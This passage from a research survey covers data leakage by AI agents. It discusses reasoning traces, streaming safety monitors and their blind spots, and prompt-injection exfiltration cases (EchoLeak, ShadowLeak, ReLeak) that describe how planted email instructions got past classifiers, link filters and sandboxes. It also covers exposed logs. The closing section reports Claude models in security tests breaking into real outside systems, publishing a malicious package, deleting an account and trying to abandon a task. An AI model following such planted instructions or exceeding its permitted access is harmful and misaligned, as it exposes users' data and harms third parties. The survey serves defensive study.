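Models did not need to leak information to do the task. In one case, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B received identical information and had to check whether two records used in a background check matched. Both confirmed the match, but Qwen3-32B also explained that a code in the records indicated time in custody and a court outcome.

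Qiao and colleagues also compared answers with reasoning traces for the four models that provided them. Of 4,000 pairs, 2,855 leaked in both places, 440 only in the trace, 402 only in the answer and 303 in neither. Checking only the answers would therefore have missed about 12% of the leaking pairs. Checking only the traces would have missed about 11%, so reading the reasoning can't replace reading the answer. The 12% missed by checking answers is a much smaller gap than AgentLeak found between outputs and messages, mainly because the answers themselves leaked so often.

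Privacy instructions and training each reduced leaks, but most remained. With reasoning switched on, the best of three privacy instructions lowered the share of leaking answers from 81.4% to 69.8%, while the share of completed tasks fell from 97.9% to 94.2%. Training Qwen3-32B on examples of safe answers reduced its leak rate from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of cases, with reasoning switched off.

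The cases were designed to elicit the inference, so 88.6% is not an estimate of how often this happens in everyday use. A check that examines one item at a time would miss this kind of leak. A restaurant charge and a calendar entry would each pass, because the sensitive fact exists only after the agent combines them. A monitor would have to compare the combined result with what the task required.

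### Whether internal sharing is a leak

Many of these results depend on counting text as leaked when no outsider has read it. Huang and colleagues define leakage as what an observer outside the system can recover, and by that definition most of the private data in AgentLeak's messages has not leaked. Two agents may run on the same model, on the same company's servers, and the first already has the whole record, so passing it to the second gives no new person access. Removing it from the messages makes measurably more tasks fail.

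Whether a change improves privacy can depend on what a benchmark counts as a leak. In AgentLeak, splitting the work between two agents reduced leaks in the final output from 43.2% to 27.2%. But the same change made privacy worse when unnecessary internal sharing was also counted, with leaks in 68.9% of runs.

El Yagoubi and colleagues reply by citing the principle of *data minimisation*, under which each part of a system should receive only the data it needs. They distinguish three degrees of harm: breaking that principle, increasing the risk of a later breach, and an actual breach, in which an unauthorised person gets the data. They say that AgentLeak mainly measures the first and the conditions for the second, and that not all oversharing is a breach. Their legal argument rests on European data protection law, which requires organisations to build data minimisation into their systems, and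 on United States health privacy rules, which contain a "minimum necessary" standard. They acknowledge that it is still unclear how such laws apply to messages between software agents.

The practical argument depends on how often internal text later reaches someone else. AgentLeak doesn't measure this for messages between agents, but the studies of reasoning give some idea. In tests by Green and colleagues, reasoning spilled into about one answer in 18, and Panfilov and colleagues found passwords in sessions that their owners had published. Data has also left real products through tool calls and logs. These findings don't give a general rate, but they make it hard to defend the assumption that internal text stays internal unless there is evidence about the particular system.

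Knowing who operates each part resolves much of the disagreement. If an outside company runs the clinic's insurance agent, sending it the mother's full record is a disclosure under either definition. If the clinic runs both agents and deletes the messages within the hour, the objection is much stronger. A benchmark can accommodate both views by reporting the channels separately, as Otroshi Shahreza does for leaks in the answer, leaks only in the reasoning, and the total. Qiao and colleagues don't record who reads the answer, so their leak rate doesn't distinguish a conclusion that reaches a manager from one that only the user sees.

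Data minimisation also helps when nobody can be sure that an agent is trustworthy. A company may have good reason to treat its second agent as part of the same trusted system, but a prompt injection could make that agent act against the company, and a misaligned model might misuse the data without any outside attacker. In either case, the agent could not pass on a diagnosis it never received.

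## Tests of monitors that read a reply as it is written

Many tasks need some sensitive data, so something has to check the text on its way to the user. A final-output filter can't start until the model has finished writing. According to *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), a product that uses one can either show the text immediately and withdraw it if the filter flags it, or make every user wait for the whole reply. Streaming monitors try to avoid both problems by checking the text as the model writes it.

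### Text that appears and then disappears

In February 2023, Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*, watched Microsoft's Bing chatbot write a list of destructive acts that included stealing nuclear access codes, before a generic error message replaced it. Roose still published a description of the list. In January 2025, the *Guardian* reported that a user in Mexico had asked DeepSeek's chatbot about free speech in China and seen part of a critical answer before it disappeared. DeepSeek's filter was censoring a political topic, but deletion would work just as badly for a secret. Any software that received the stream may also have kept a copy.

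Some commercial services let customers choose between delaying text until it has been checked and showing it immediately, then removing it if it fails the check. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, its Azure service by default held text in a buffer, checked it and released it in chunks. An "asynchronous" setting showed each token immediately and ran the check in the background. Microsoft promised a warning within about 1,000 characters (roughly 250 tokens of English) of the offending text, and left it to the customer's software to remove what the user had seen. Amazon's Bedrock service offered the same two modes, but could not mask sensitive information in the asynchronous one.

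### How many tokens escape

Suppose a model writes 80 tokens per second and a monitor checks the text after every 32 tokens. Each check takes 0.2 seconds, during which the model writes another 16 tokens. If the product shows text immediately and the harmful part starts with the first token of a chunk, the user sees

32 + 80 × 0.2 = 48 tokens

of it before the reply stops. If the harmful part starts with the last token of the chunk, the user sees 17.

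If the product instead holds each chunk until the monitor clears it, none of these tokens escape. The first chunk appears after

32/80 + 0.2 = 0.6 seconds

Later chunks follow every 0.4 seconds, the time the model takes to write one. As long as each check takes less time than that, the user notices the delay only at the start.

The two results describe the same stretch of text, because a model that writes 80 tokens per second produces 48 tokens in 0.6 seconds. The user either waits for that stretch or sees it unchecked. Smaller chunks shorten it, but only until the checks can no longer keep up:

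| Arrangement | Most harmful tokens the user can see | Wait for the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Show immediately, check every 32 tokens | 48 | Almost none |
| Show immediately, check every 16 tokens | 32 | Almost none |
| Hold each chunk of 32 tokens | 0 | 0.6 seconds |
| Hold each chunk of 16 tokens | 0 | 0.4 seconds |
| Hold a whole reply of 600 tokens | 0 | 7.7 seconds |

The zeros hold only if the monitor detects the harm in the chunk where it starts. If the monitor needs the next chunk to detect it, the first chunk will already be on the screen.

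*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that holds back text in whole sentences, which are easier to judge than fragments. It checks each sentence while the model writes the next, so the reader sees the text about one sentence late. On average across five benchmarks, it caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within the first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones, though that false alarm rate was 15.2% on one benchmark.

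Other monitors check every token. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven monitors running on data-centre chips took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds per decision. A model that writes 80 tokens per second takes 12.5 milliseconds per token, so any of the seven could stop the reply before the next token appeared. But these timings don't show how many harmful tokens a monitor lets through before it recognises a problem. There may be several, and the number depends mostly on the monitor's training.

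### Training a monitor on unfinished replies

A classifier trained on complete replies makes many mistakes on partial ones. Li and colleagues found that such a classifier wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless replies when it read them whole, and 37% when it judged the same replies token by token.

Their alternative, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns from labels on individual tokens. They collected 29,082 pairs of prompts and replies, 12,837 of them with harmful replies, and had a language model label every sentence. Within harmful sentences, a program marked words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and words like "of" as harmless. They had first tried asking a language model to pick out the harmful words, but judged the results unreliable.

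The monitor then learns two tasks together. One part scores each token using only the text so far, and another scores the whole reply. A third term in the training penalises disagreement between them:

penalty = −log(1 − c_hol + c_hol × c_tok)

Here c_hol is the estimated probability that the whole reply is harmful, and c_tok is the highest score of any single token. If c_hol is 0.9 and c_tok is 0.1, the penalty is 1.66 (using natural logarithms). If c_tok rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. The penalty trains the token scorer to find harm that the whole-reply scorer detected from the full text. After training, the developers discard the whole-reply scorer, and the monitor stops a reply once it has counted *k* harmful tokens.

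With *k* set to 4, the largest version missed 2.8% of harmful replies and stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. On average, the monitor needed to read only the first 18% of a harmful reply. Raising *k* from 1 (the strictest setting) to 10 (the most lenient) reduced the share of alarms that were false from about 16% to 2%, but increased the share of harmful replies missed from 1% to 9%.

These results come from test data with the same kind of labels as the training data. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes substantial noise in those labels, partly because a word's harmfulness depends on its context. The 18% figure is also a poor measure of speed unless we know where in each reply the harm began.

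Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Stream, which later monitors are usually compared with, is trained on labels that mark where a reply becomes harmful. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), several models continue the reply from each token. If at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or borderline, a judge model assesses whether the text so far is already unsafe, ignoring what might follow. The first token that meets both conditions is labelled as the start of the harm. In a test on 813 unsafe replies, the monitor's first alarm fell within the sentence that human annotators had marked as the start of the harm nearly 86% of the time.

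StreamGuard, the monitor that Kavumba and colleagues built, doesn't need an exact starting point. It forecasts how harmful the rest of the reply is likely to be. For each prefix (the reply up to a given token), four language models write four continuations each, and a judge gives every completed reply a score between 0 and 1. The average is the target that StreamGuard learns to predict:

target = (score₁ + score₂ + … + score₁₆) / 16

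If 12 of a prefix's 16 continuations score 1 and the other four score 0, the target is 0.75, even if the prefix contains nothing harmful yet. An introduction to bomb-making instructions can therefore get a high score before the first instruction appears.

On the same 813 replies, StreamGuard stopped 92.6% by the end of the sentence where the harm began, stopped another 2.5% after that sentence and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream missed 7.9%. Their false alarm rates were 4.5% and 4.6% on harmless replies that use the vocabulary of dangerous ones. Stopping by the end of the sentence counts as on time in this test, but a user who sees text immediately could have read most of the sentence by then.

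### A second check before stopping

*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adds a slower check to reduce false alarms. When a fast monitor flags a token, a second model roughly predicts the rest of the reply, reasons about the whole and classifies it as safe or unsafe. The system stops the reply only if both models classify it as unsafe. For example, the fast monitor might flag the word "overdose" in advice on preventing one, and the second model could overrule it.

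To train the second model, the researchers cut replies short and had GPT-4o forecast how each would continue and judge its safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the forecasts with the real continuations, and the researchers discarded poor matches. The fast monitor, which has 0.6 billion parameters, learned from token labels produced by a larger version of Qwen3Guard-Stream.

When FreoStream guarded GPT-4o, it wrongly blocked 7.2% of sensitive but harmless requests, compared with 28.4% for the original fast monitor. The success rate of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training, fell from 17.2% to 12.5%. Without the second model, FreoStream wrongly blocked 28.7% of the harmless requests, and 12.0% of jailbreaks succeeded. The second model therefore accounts for nearly all the reduction in wrongly blocked requests, but it occasionally overrules a correct alarm.

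Further training of the fast monitor produced the better defence against jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues credit a method that extracts the safety-related part of what the monitor learns from the reasoning examples. But in their formula, this part always lies along the same line as the ordinary safety update, so for the fast monitor the reasoning examples mainly change the size of each training step. Extra training on the larger monitor's labels could explain much of the gain, and the published comparisons don't test this.

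The second check also takes time, and the reply continues while it runs. If the second model writes as fast as the model it monitors and reasons for 100 tokens, the user receives another 100 tokens of the reply in that time, unless the product holds them back. *PGuard* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a fast monitor scores all traffic and passes only flagged content to a slower reasoning model.

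| Monitor | When it stops harmful replies | What it misses | What it stops wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor | After 18% of the reply, on average | 2.8% of harmful replies | 2.3% of harmless replies |
| StreamGuard | By the end of the first harmful sentence in 92.6% of cases | 4.9% of harmful replies | 4.5% of harmless replies that resemble dangerous ones |
| FreoStream, guarding GPT-4o | No figure in the main results | 12.5% of jailbreak attempts | 7.2% of sensitive but harmless requests |

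The three tests used different data, so the table can't show which monitor is best. FreoStream's test was probably the hardest, because it used attacks designed to disguise harmful requests.

### Why stopping earlier costs more false alarms

Suppose the clinic's assistant has written "Her appointment is on Thursday because of her". The next words could be "usual check-up" or "new epilepsy medication". A monitor that has only the text so far must treat both replies the same way.

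If four of 16 likely continuations of a reply reveal the diagnosis, a perfect forecast of a leak is 0.25. A monitor that stops replies at scores of 0.5 or more lets this reply continue and has to catch the diagnosis when it appears. A monitor that stops replies at 0.2 or more prevents all four leaks but also blocks the 12 harmless continuations. Better training can make the forecast more accurate, but it can't show which of the 16 continuations the model will write.

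Holding text back helps because the monitor can read the next few words before the user does. It helps less when a reply becomes harmful gradually, over more text than the product holds back.

Kavumba and colleagues measured this trade-off by changing only StreamGuard's training target. Using the most harmful of the 16 continuations instead of the average raised the share of replies stopped on time from 92.6% to 95.1%, but false alarms rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. Using the least harmful one reduced false alarms to 4.1%, but the share of replies stopped on time fell to 82.5%.

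*Run One, Get Two* (2026) fixes the false-alarm rate and measures the delay. Reducing the permitted rate from 5% to 1% increased the median delay of its own monitor, ToRA, from 5 tokens to 8.3, and that of Qwen3Guard-Stream from 7 to 17. In a single trial without labels showing where the harm began, ToRA caught about as many unsafe replies at the 5% rate, but its median delay was 25 tokens rather than 5.

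False-alarm rates also depend heavily on what users ask about. In tests for the *SingProbe Technical Report*, the best streaming monitors wrongly flagged at most a few hundredths of a percent of replies to questions on subjects like maths, programming and general knowledge. The rates of 4% to 5% come from harmless replies that sound dangerous. A strict monitor that would draw few complaints in a homework helper might therefore interrupt many legitimate answers in a medical service.

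### Reacting to the question instead of the reply

The first sentence was already harmful in 91% of the 813 replies used to test StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream. A monitor could do well on such a test by reacting to a dangerous-sounding question and barely reading the reply.

*HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) tests whether a monitor responds to the reply or just to the prompt, using 332 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, but one becomes harmful partway through and the other stays safe. Before corrective training, the monitor handled only 13.9% of pairs correctly. It flagged both replies in 45.8% of pairs and neither in 40.4%. In a later version, over a third of the false alarms came within the first three tokens of a reply, when the monitor had little besides the prompt to go on.

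SingStreamBench, the benchmark introduced with SingProbe, places harmless passages before harmful ones. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard-Stream had a 95% chance of scoring a random harmful token above a random harmless one on the Streaming Content Monitor's data, but an 87% chance on SingStreamBench. SingProbe, which reads the model's internal calculations rather than its text, scored 96% on SingStreamBench. However, *Run One, Get Two* points out that the same language model labelled where the harm starts in the benchmark and annotated SingProbe's training data, which may have favoured SingProbe.

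Monitors of agents have a similar problem. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) includes transcripts in which an agent begins a harmful task and then refuses to continue. Most models used as monitors flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts, even though the researchers had set a limit of 10%. An early alarm can usefully prompt a person to read the transcript, but it is a poor reason to cut off an answer automatically.

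### Secrets that fit in a few tokens

These tests all score harmful content, such as instructions for a crime, mostly in visible replies. Stopping instructions after 18% of the text may make them useless, but a diagnosis can be a single word, which has already been revealed if the reply stops just after it. These monitors are more reliable when they wait for more tokens, but even that wait could reveal the diagnosis. The Streaming Content Monitor waits for four harmful tokens at its usual setting, and Qwen3Guard-Stream waits for two in a row. ToRA's median delay of five tokens, the shortest in its comparison, is also too long. To protect short secrets, a product has to hold text back until the monitor has checked it, which also makes it harder for an eavesdropper to measure individual tokens.

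The monitor would also need to be told which records the user may see, and these tests don't provide that information. "Her new epilepsy medication" is an ordinary phrase in a reply to the mother but a leak in a reply to her son. Qwen3Guard has a category for personal information, but a monitor can't determine what a user may see from the prompt and reply alone. No published result shows how often these monitors would catch such a leak.

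Two of the tests include reasoning traces, but like the others, they look for harmful content, not private data. When the text included reasoning, Qwen3Guard-Stream caught about 67% of unsafe cases within the first 128 tokens. Its developers found reasoning much harder to judge than a polished answer. On Yu and colleagues' benchmark, which also includes reasoning, three monitors designed for complete replies wrongly flagged between 45% and 59% of safe cases. A developer who used one of these monitors on reasoning traces would interrupt about half of harmless work.

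None of the streaming tests covers tool-call arguments. A tool usually receives its arguments all at once, so if a model puts a diagnosis in a calendar entry, a monitor that stops the reply a few tokens later can't retrieve the diagnosis from the calendar company. Preventing that leak requires an action check, which examines the tool call before the system sends it.

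## Case reports of data leaving through tool calls and logs

Willison (2025) reports in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that attackers' favourite method against AI assistants had appeared in about a dozen products by June 2025. In this method, planted text makes the assistant look up private data and put it in a web address.

### Why a web address is a message

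A web address identifies a server and what to fetch from it. The second part can contain almost any text. A search engine, for example, usually receives the search words in the address of the results page. The server receives the whole address before it sends anything back, and most servers log it. Whoever runs the server can read the text even if the requested page doesn't exist or the requested image is a single transparent dot.

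Suppose the clinic's assistant ended its confirmation with a small picture whose address contained the word "epilepsy". The son's browser would request the picture as soon as the reply appeared, sending his mother's diagnosis to the owner of the image server. The son would see only a logo, or nothing at all. Encrypting the connection wouldn't help, because the image server decrypts the request.

A web address can carry far more data than most of the covert channels that worried the US government in the 1980s. If each character can be any of 64 letters, digits and symbols, it carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits. A 128-bit key, which would take 21 minutes to leak at the Orange Book's auditing threshold, therefore fits in 22 characters of a single request.

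Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, calls the three things an attacker needs to steal data through an AI system the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from the attacker, and a way to send data out. An assistant that reads its user's email has the first two once an attacker emails that user.

### EchoLeak: an image that nobody had to click

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security research team, told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot leak this material by sending one email, which the recipient didn't have to open. If Copilot later retrieved the email while answering an ordinary question, it could follow the instructions inside and put private data into the address of an image. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack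 could reach anything in Copilot's context, meaning whatever it had retrieved for that conversation.

*EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, describes how several of Microsoft's safeguards against this failed. A classifier that looked for planted instructions missed the email because its instructions were subtle. A filter for outside links did not recognise every form a link can take. The user would still have had to click a link, but browsers load images automatically. The browser was supposed to load images only from approved addresses, but one of those belonged to Microsoft's own Teams service, which could fetch material from elsewhere.

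The user would have seen an answer from Copilot and no sign that data had left. The company might have had a record of the request, since it came from an employee's browser and passed through the company's network. But it would have looked like the requests that an office using Microsoft 365 sends to Microsoft all day.

Microsoft finished its fix in May, about four months after the report, and customers did not have to install anything. Aim Labs published its findings in June. The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE's record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and describes it in one sentence, as a way for an unauthorised attacker to "disclose information over a network". The record does not mention that the data left through an image.

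### ShadowLeak: a request from the developer's own servers

In EchoLeak, the address was part of Copilot's reply, so a filter on the raw text could have caught it. Radware, a network security company, found a leak in Deep Research in which the address never appeared in the reply. Deep Research is a ChatGPT agent that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. Users can connect it to their email.

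Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a test in which an inbox contained a genuine message with an employee's name and home address, and a second message with hidden instructions. When the user asked the agent to research the day's emails, it read both messages and then opened a web page belonging to the attacker, with the employee's details in the URL. The user saw no request for permission and no sign of the visit. Radware expected the same method to work on other sources that customers can connect, such as shared files, calendars and chat messages.

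The agent rejected Radware's early attempts as malicious, and sometimes it searched for the suspicious address online instead of opening it. The researchers made progress partly because the agent displayed some of its reasoning, which helped them work out which tools it had and where its restrictions applied. A reasoning trace can expose a system's defences as well as its users' data. In the final version of the attack, the agent disguised the personal details before making the request, so the software that carried out the request received only a harmless-looking string. Radware reports that this version succeeded every time, but doesn't give the number of attempts.

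OpenAI already restricted the addresses from which ChatGPT could display images, but Radware found no comparable restriction on the addresses the agent could open itself. Data that could not reach a server through an image request could therefore reach the same server when the agent opened an address there.

The request also came from OpenAI's servers instead of the user's computer, so an employer that inspected every connection on its own network would not have seen it. Only OpenAI and the attacker could have had a record of it.

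Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and acknowledged it on September 3. ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), a notice from Thailand's national computer emergency team, gives the same dates for the report and the fix. Neither source explains what OpenAI changed.

Radware recommends removing hidden text from emails before an agent reads them and, as a stronger defence, monitoring whether the agent's actions still match what the user wanted. At the time, Radware was recruiting customers to try a monitoring product of this kind. Monitoring is sensible, but Radware's own test would have been a hard case for it. The user had asked the agent to check every source that might have information about a process for new employees, and opening a page that supposedly holds an employee's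 profile fits that request quite well.

### ReLeak: three new exits from Copilot

Cato Networks bought Aim Labs' parent company in September 2025, and the same team went back to Copilot. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) disclosed three more ways to steal data with an email that nobody opens. All three got past the protections Microsoft had built for Copilot against planted instructions.

In one case, which resembled EchoLeak, Copilot put confidential data in an image address. When the browser loaded the image, Microsoft's Bing service passed the request on to the attacker's server. In another, Copilot saved a document containing a link with the data in it, and Microsoft's background software later followed the link. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, this could happen after the chat had ended, too late for a streaming monitor to stop it. In the third, Copilot ran a program that sent the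 data out directly. The program ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that Microsoft's documentation described as cut off from the network, but the request went through.

The user would have seen an ordinary reply in each case. Only the saved document would have left evidence in the customer's own storage, because the file still contained the link. Any record of the program's outgoing request would have been on Microsoft's systems.

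Cato reported the flaws to Microsoft between July 29 and August 20, 2026. Microsoft fixed the sandbox flaw on September 17, the route through saved files on November 11 and the one through Bing on November 15, according to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. The sandbox flaw stayed open for four to seven weeks after being reported, and the other two for about 12 to 16. Microsoft rated the sandbox flaw critical, with a score of 8.6. When the research was published in December, two of the three entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities were still placeholders.

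| | EchoLeak | ShadowLeak | ReLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker could reach | Anything Copilot had retrieved | The connected inbox, and probably other connected sources | Confidential company data available to Copilot |
| What the user saw | An ordinary reply | Nothing unusual | An ordinary reply, in one case with a saved file |
| Who could have had a record of the request | The customer and Microsoft | OpenAI | Microsoft, and the customer for images and saved files |
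| Time from report to fix | About four months | Six to seven weeks | Four to 16 weeks |

The times in the last row are minimums, because each flaw existed before somebody reported it.

Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Two other cases from 2026 support this. In June, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described how one click on a link could expose emails, meeting details, files and login codes through Copilot's search feature. The link led to a real Microsoft site, so tools for blocking suspicious links were unlikely to stop it, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026). The link carried the attacker's instructions in, and another web address carried the data out. Mascellino's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (2026) reported that in August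 Atlassian, which makes project management software, fixed a flaw that let a single link turn its Rovo assistant against the company using it.

SearchLeak also depended on a race condition in the code that removes dangerous elements from Copilot's reply. A race condition is a bug in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Products that show users text before a filter has read it have a similar problem, but in SearchLeak the text could reach an attacker.

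Data left through Bing in SearchLeak and in one part of ReLeak, and through Teams in EchoLeak. In all three, a list of trusted addresses did little to stop the leak because a trusted service would make requests on someone else's behalf. Microsoft fixed each route as researchers found it, but Copilot could still follow an attacker's text as if it were a legitimate instruction, so another feature that could contact a server then became a way to send data out.

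### What "no known victims" means

Nobody has reported a real theft through EchoLeak or ReLeak. Microsoft said that attackers had not exploited EchoLeak, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The EchoLeak record in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, includes an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that lists "Exploitation: none". In CISA's scoring system, this means the agency knew of no attacks and no public working example. CISA made the entry on June 14, 2025, three days after the flaw became public, so it can't be the result of a long search.

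How reassuring this is depends on what records the vendor could search. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days could have checked only about a quarter of the four months between Aim Labs' report and Microsoft's fix, and none of the time before the report. Customers couldn't check for ShadowLeak attacks themselves.

Audit logs can also be incomplete. In August 2025 Microsoft fixed a flaw that let Copilot read a file without leaving the usual entry in the customer's audit log. Zack Korman, the security researcher who reported it, said that Microsoft decided not to notify customers or list the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A customer checking its logs from before the fix might therefore take a missing entry as proof that nobody had accessed a file.

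Case reports can't show how common such leaks are, partly because they leave out flaws that nobody found and flaws that vendors fixed quietly. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak weeks before the public heard of it, and the case might still be unknown if Radware had not published it. Attackers who succeed also have no reason to publish. Three of the five cases here concern Microsoft, possibly because Copilot is unusually weak. It may also be because many researchers study a product with access to so many companies' files, and because Microsoft publishes more records of flaws in its online services than its competitors do.

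### Logs that outlive the conversation

Unlike a leak through a web address, a leak from a log doesn't require an attacker to influence the assistant, only someone to find the log. In January 2025 Wiz, a cloud security company, found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats in plain text, secret keys for other software and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. The oldest entries dated from January 6. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it at the end of the month.

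Users had no way to notice the exposure, and filtering DeepSeek's answers would not have prevented it, because the chats were stored in a system that engineers use to find faults. It is unclear whether anyone else copied the data before the finder discovered it. Vulnerability catalogues usually cover flaws in products, so one company's unsecured database is unlikely to get an entry, and the public account comes almost entirely from the finder.

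In September 2025 the news site Cybernews reported a similar exposure at Vyro AI, which makes apps for chatting and generating images. The company had left open 116 gigabytes of logs containing users' prompts and the tokens that keep people logged in. A stolen token can let someone into an account without the password, so anyone who found the logs might also have seen other data in users' accounts.

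Vyro's database held only two to seven days of logs at a time, which limited what a thief could take in one visit. But new entries kept arriving, so someone who returned every few days could have collected all the logs written while the database was open.

Agents make logs more sensitive because developers need more detail to find out why an agent failed. At each step, tracing tools record the prompt, the model's output, the arguments it passed to a tool and the result. If an agent fixing a program opens a configuration file that contains a database password, the trace will contain the password too. No attack is needed, and the agent's final answer may be just "I fixed the connection error". This is one way that real passwords can end up in agent sessions like those Panfilov and colleagues found online.

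OpenAI's toolkit for building agents records traces by default, including the inputs and outputs of models and tools. OpenAI's documentation says these may contain sensitive data and describes a setting that leaves them out. A small clinic that built its booking assistant with the toolkit could easily store a patient's record in its traces without anyone having decided to keep a copy there.

### Keeping records and deleting them

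Recording less would reduce leaks through logs, but it would also remove evidence that investigators need. Without records, OpenAI could not have checked whether anyone used ShadowLeak before Radware did. If a misaligned model sends data out without an attacker, the log may be the only evidence.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or prioritise emergency patients, to log events automatically. Their providers and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, though in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can override the AI Act's six-month minimum. The Act does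 not settle how much of a conversation a log must contain, and most of the privacy risk depends on this. A log that shows only when a tool ran and which server it contacted exposes far less than one that reproduces a patient's file.

Courts can also extend retention without warning. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright lawsuit by the *New York Times* and other publishers. The order covered chats that users had deleted and expected to disappear within 30 days. It did not affect business customers with zero data retention. The duty to keep new data ended that September.

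Those customers give up OpenAI's tracing tool in return, so they have to record their agents' steps on their own systems or do without a record. Keeping the records in-house gives the evidence to the organisation with the most reason to look at it. It also means that a small clinic has to secure the kind of database that DeepSeek, with far more engineers, left open.

As a compromise, a company could delete the text of a conversation after, say, a month but keep the time, tool, size and server name of each request for a year. When researchers disclose a new attack, the company could then search for connections to unfamiliar servers from long before the disclosure. This would have helped with ShadowLeak, where the data went directly to the attacker. It would have been less useful for EchoLeak if the log showed only the trusted Microsoft service that the browser contacted, so the company would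 need to log the final destination as well. Even these reduced records can be sensitive, because a request to an epilepsy clinic's website can reveal something about a patient after the conversation text is gone.

### Checking addresses and cleaning logs

A check on outgoing addresses has to happen before the request, because blocking the page that comes back does nothing once the server has received the address. The check also has to cover everything that can make a request, including images, the agent's browser, saved files and programs in a sandbox. OpenAI's rule for images did not protect its research agent, and Microsoft's documented rule for the sandbox did not work in practice. Customers can test for the second kind of failure by having a program in the sandbox try to contact a server they own.

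Lists of approved sites, though simple, fail when an approved site forwards requests, as the Microsoft cases showed. In January 2026 OpenAI described a check on the whole address instead. Its agents open a page automatically only if OpenAI's web crawler, which collects public pages without access to anyone's conversations, has already seen that exact address. An address containing the mother's diagnosis would almost certainly be new, so the system would avoid it or ask the user first. The drawback is that many legitimate addresses are also new, such as a link to a document a colleague shared this morning.

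This check greatly reduces how much data can leave, but some still can. If an agent can choose among N public pages that an attacker is watching, its choice can reveal up to log₂ N bits. Two pages are enough to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient takes an epilepsy drug. Information-flow control would address this by restricting what an agent may open once it has read sensitive data.

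For logs, the equivalent defence is to redact sensitive details before the entry is written to disk. Redacting later leaves the full text on disk for a time, and backups may keep it longer. Passwords and keys often have a recognisable format, so software can find many of them with fixed patterns. Medical and personal details are harder to find, and El Yagoubi and colleagues could detect most leaks only after adding a language model as a judge. Running a judge on every log entry costs money and gives another model a copy of the data.

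Redaction can also destroy evidence an investigator needs. If every name becomes "[removed]", nobody can tell whether the name in an outgoing request was the one in the patient's file. Software can instead replace each value with a code computed from the value and a secret key, so that the same name always gets the same code. An investigator can then see that a value moved from the file to the request without learning what it was. But this works only if the software recognises the value in both places. In Radware's final test, the employee's details were already encoded when the request went out. A redaction tool that missed them would have left them in the log, where anyone who knew how to decode them could read them.

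## What developers' monitors caught and missed

Companies that run large AI systems produce far more logs than their staff could read, so they rely on automated monitors, many of them language models, to read them. In 2026 several developers described how these monitors had performed on real runs. Most of their reports concern agents that broke into or interfered with outside systems, not agents that leaked users' data. The reports are still relevant to leaks because developers would need the same monitors to catch a deliberate one, and because in most of these cases an agent sent something over a connection that nobody had approved.

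### Four break-ins during security tests

The most detailed evidence comes from September 2026, when Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered other organisations' computers without permission. All four began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice system and find hidden data. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work. Anthropic had turned off its usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests.

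In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, trying to get the practice target to install it. Fifteen outside computers installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages. One of them exposed its login credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of its fictional target. It downloaded the email addresses of the company's users and deleted an account. An internal research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it realised its target was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command to do so didn't work. The model then broke into a third party's machine and read one person's personal information.

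Anthropic ran its monitors over the stored transcripts of all the incidents except the one with Opus 4.6, to see which of them would have raised an alarm:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript review, with the reasoning trace | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Flagged the incident |
| Transcript review, without the reasoning trace | Flagged about 50% of actions | No figure | Flagged nothing |
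| Action check | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% of actions | Denied 7% of actions |
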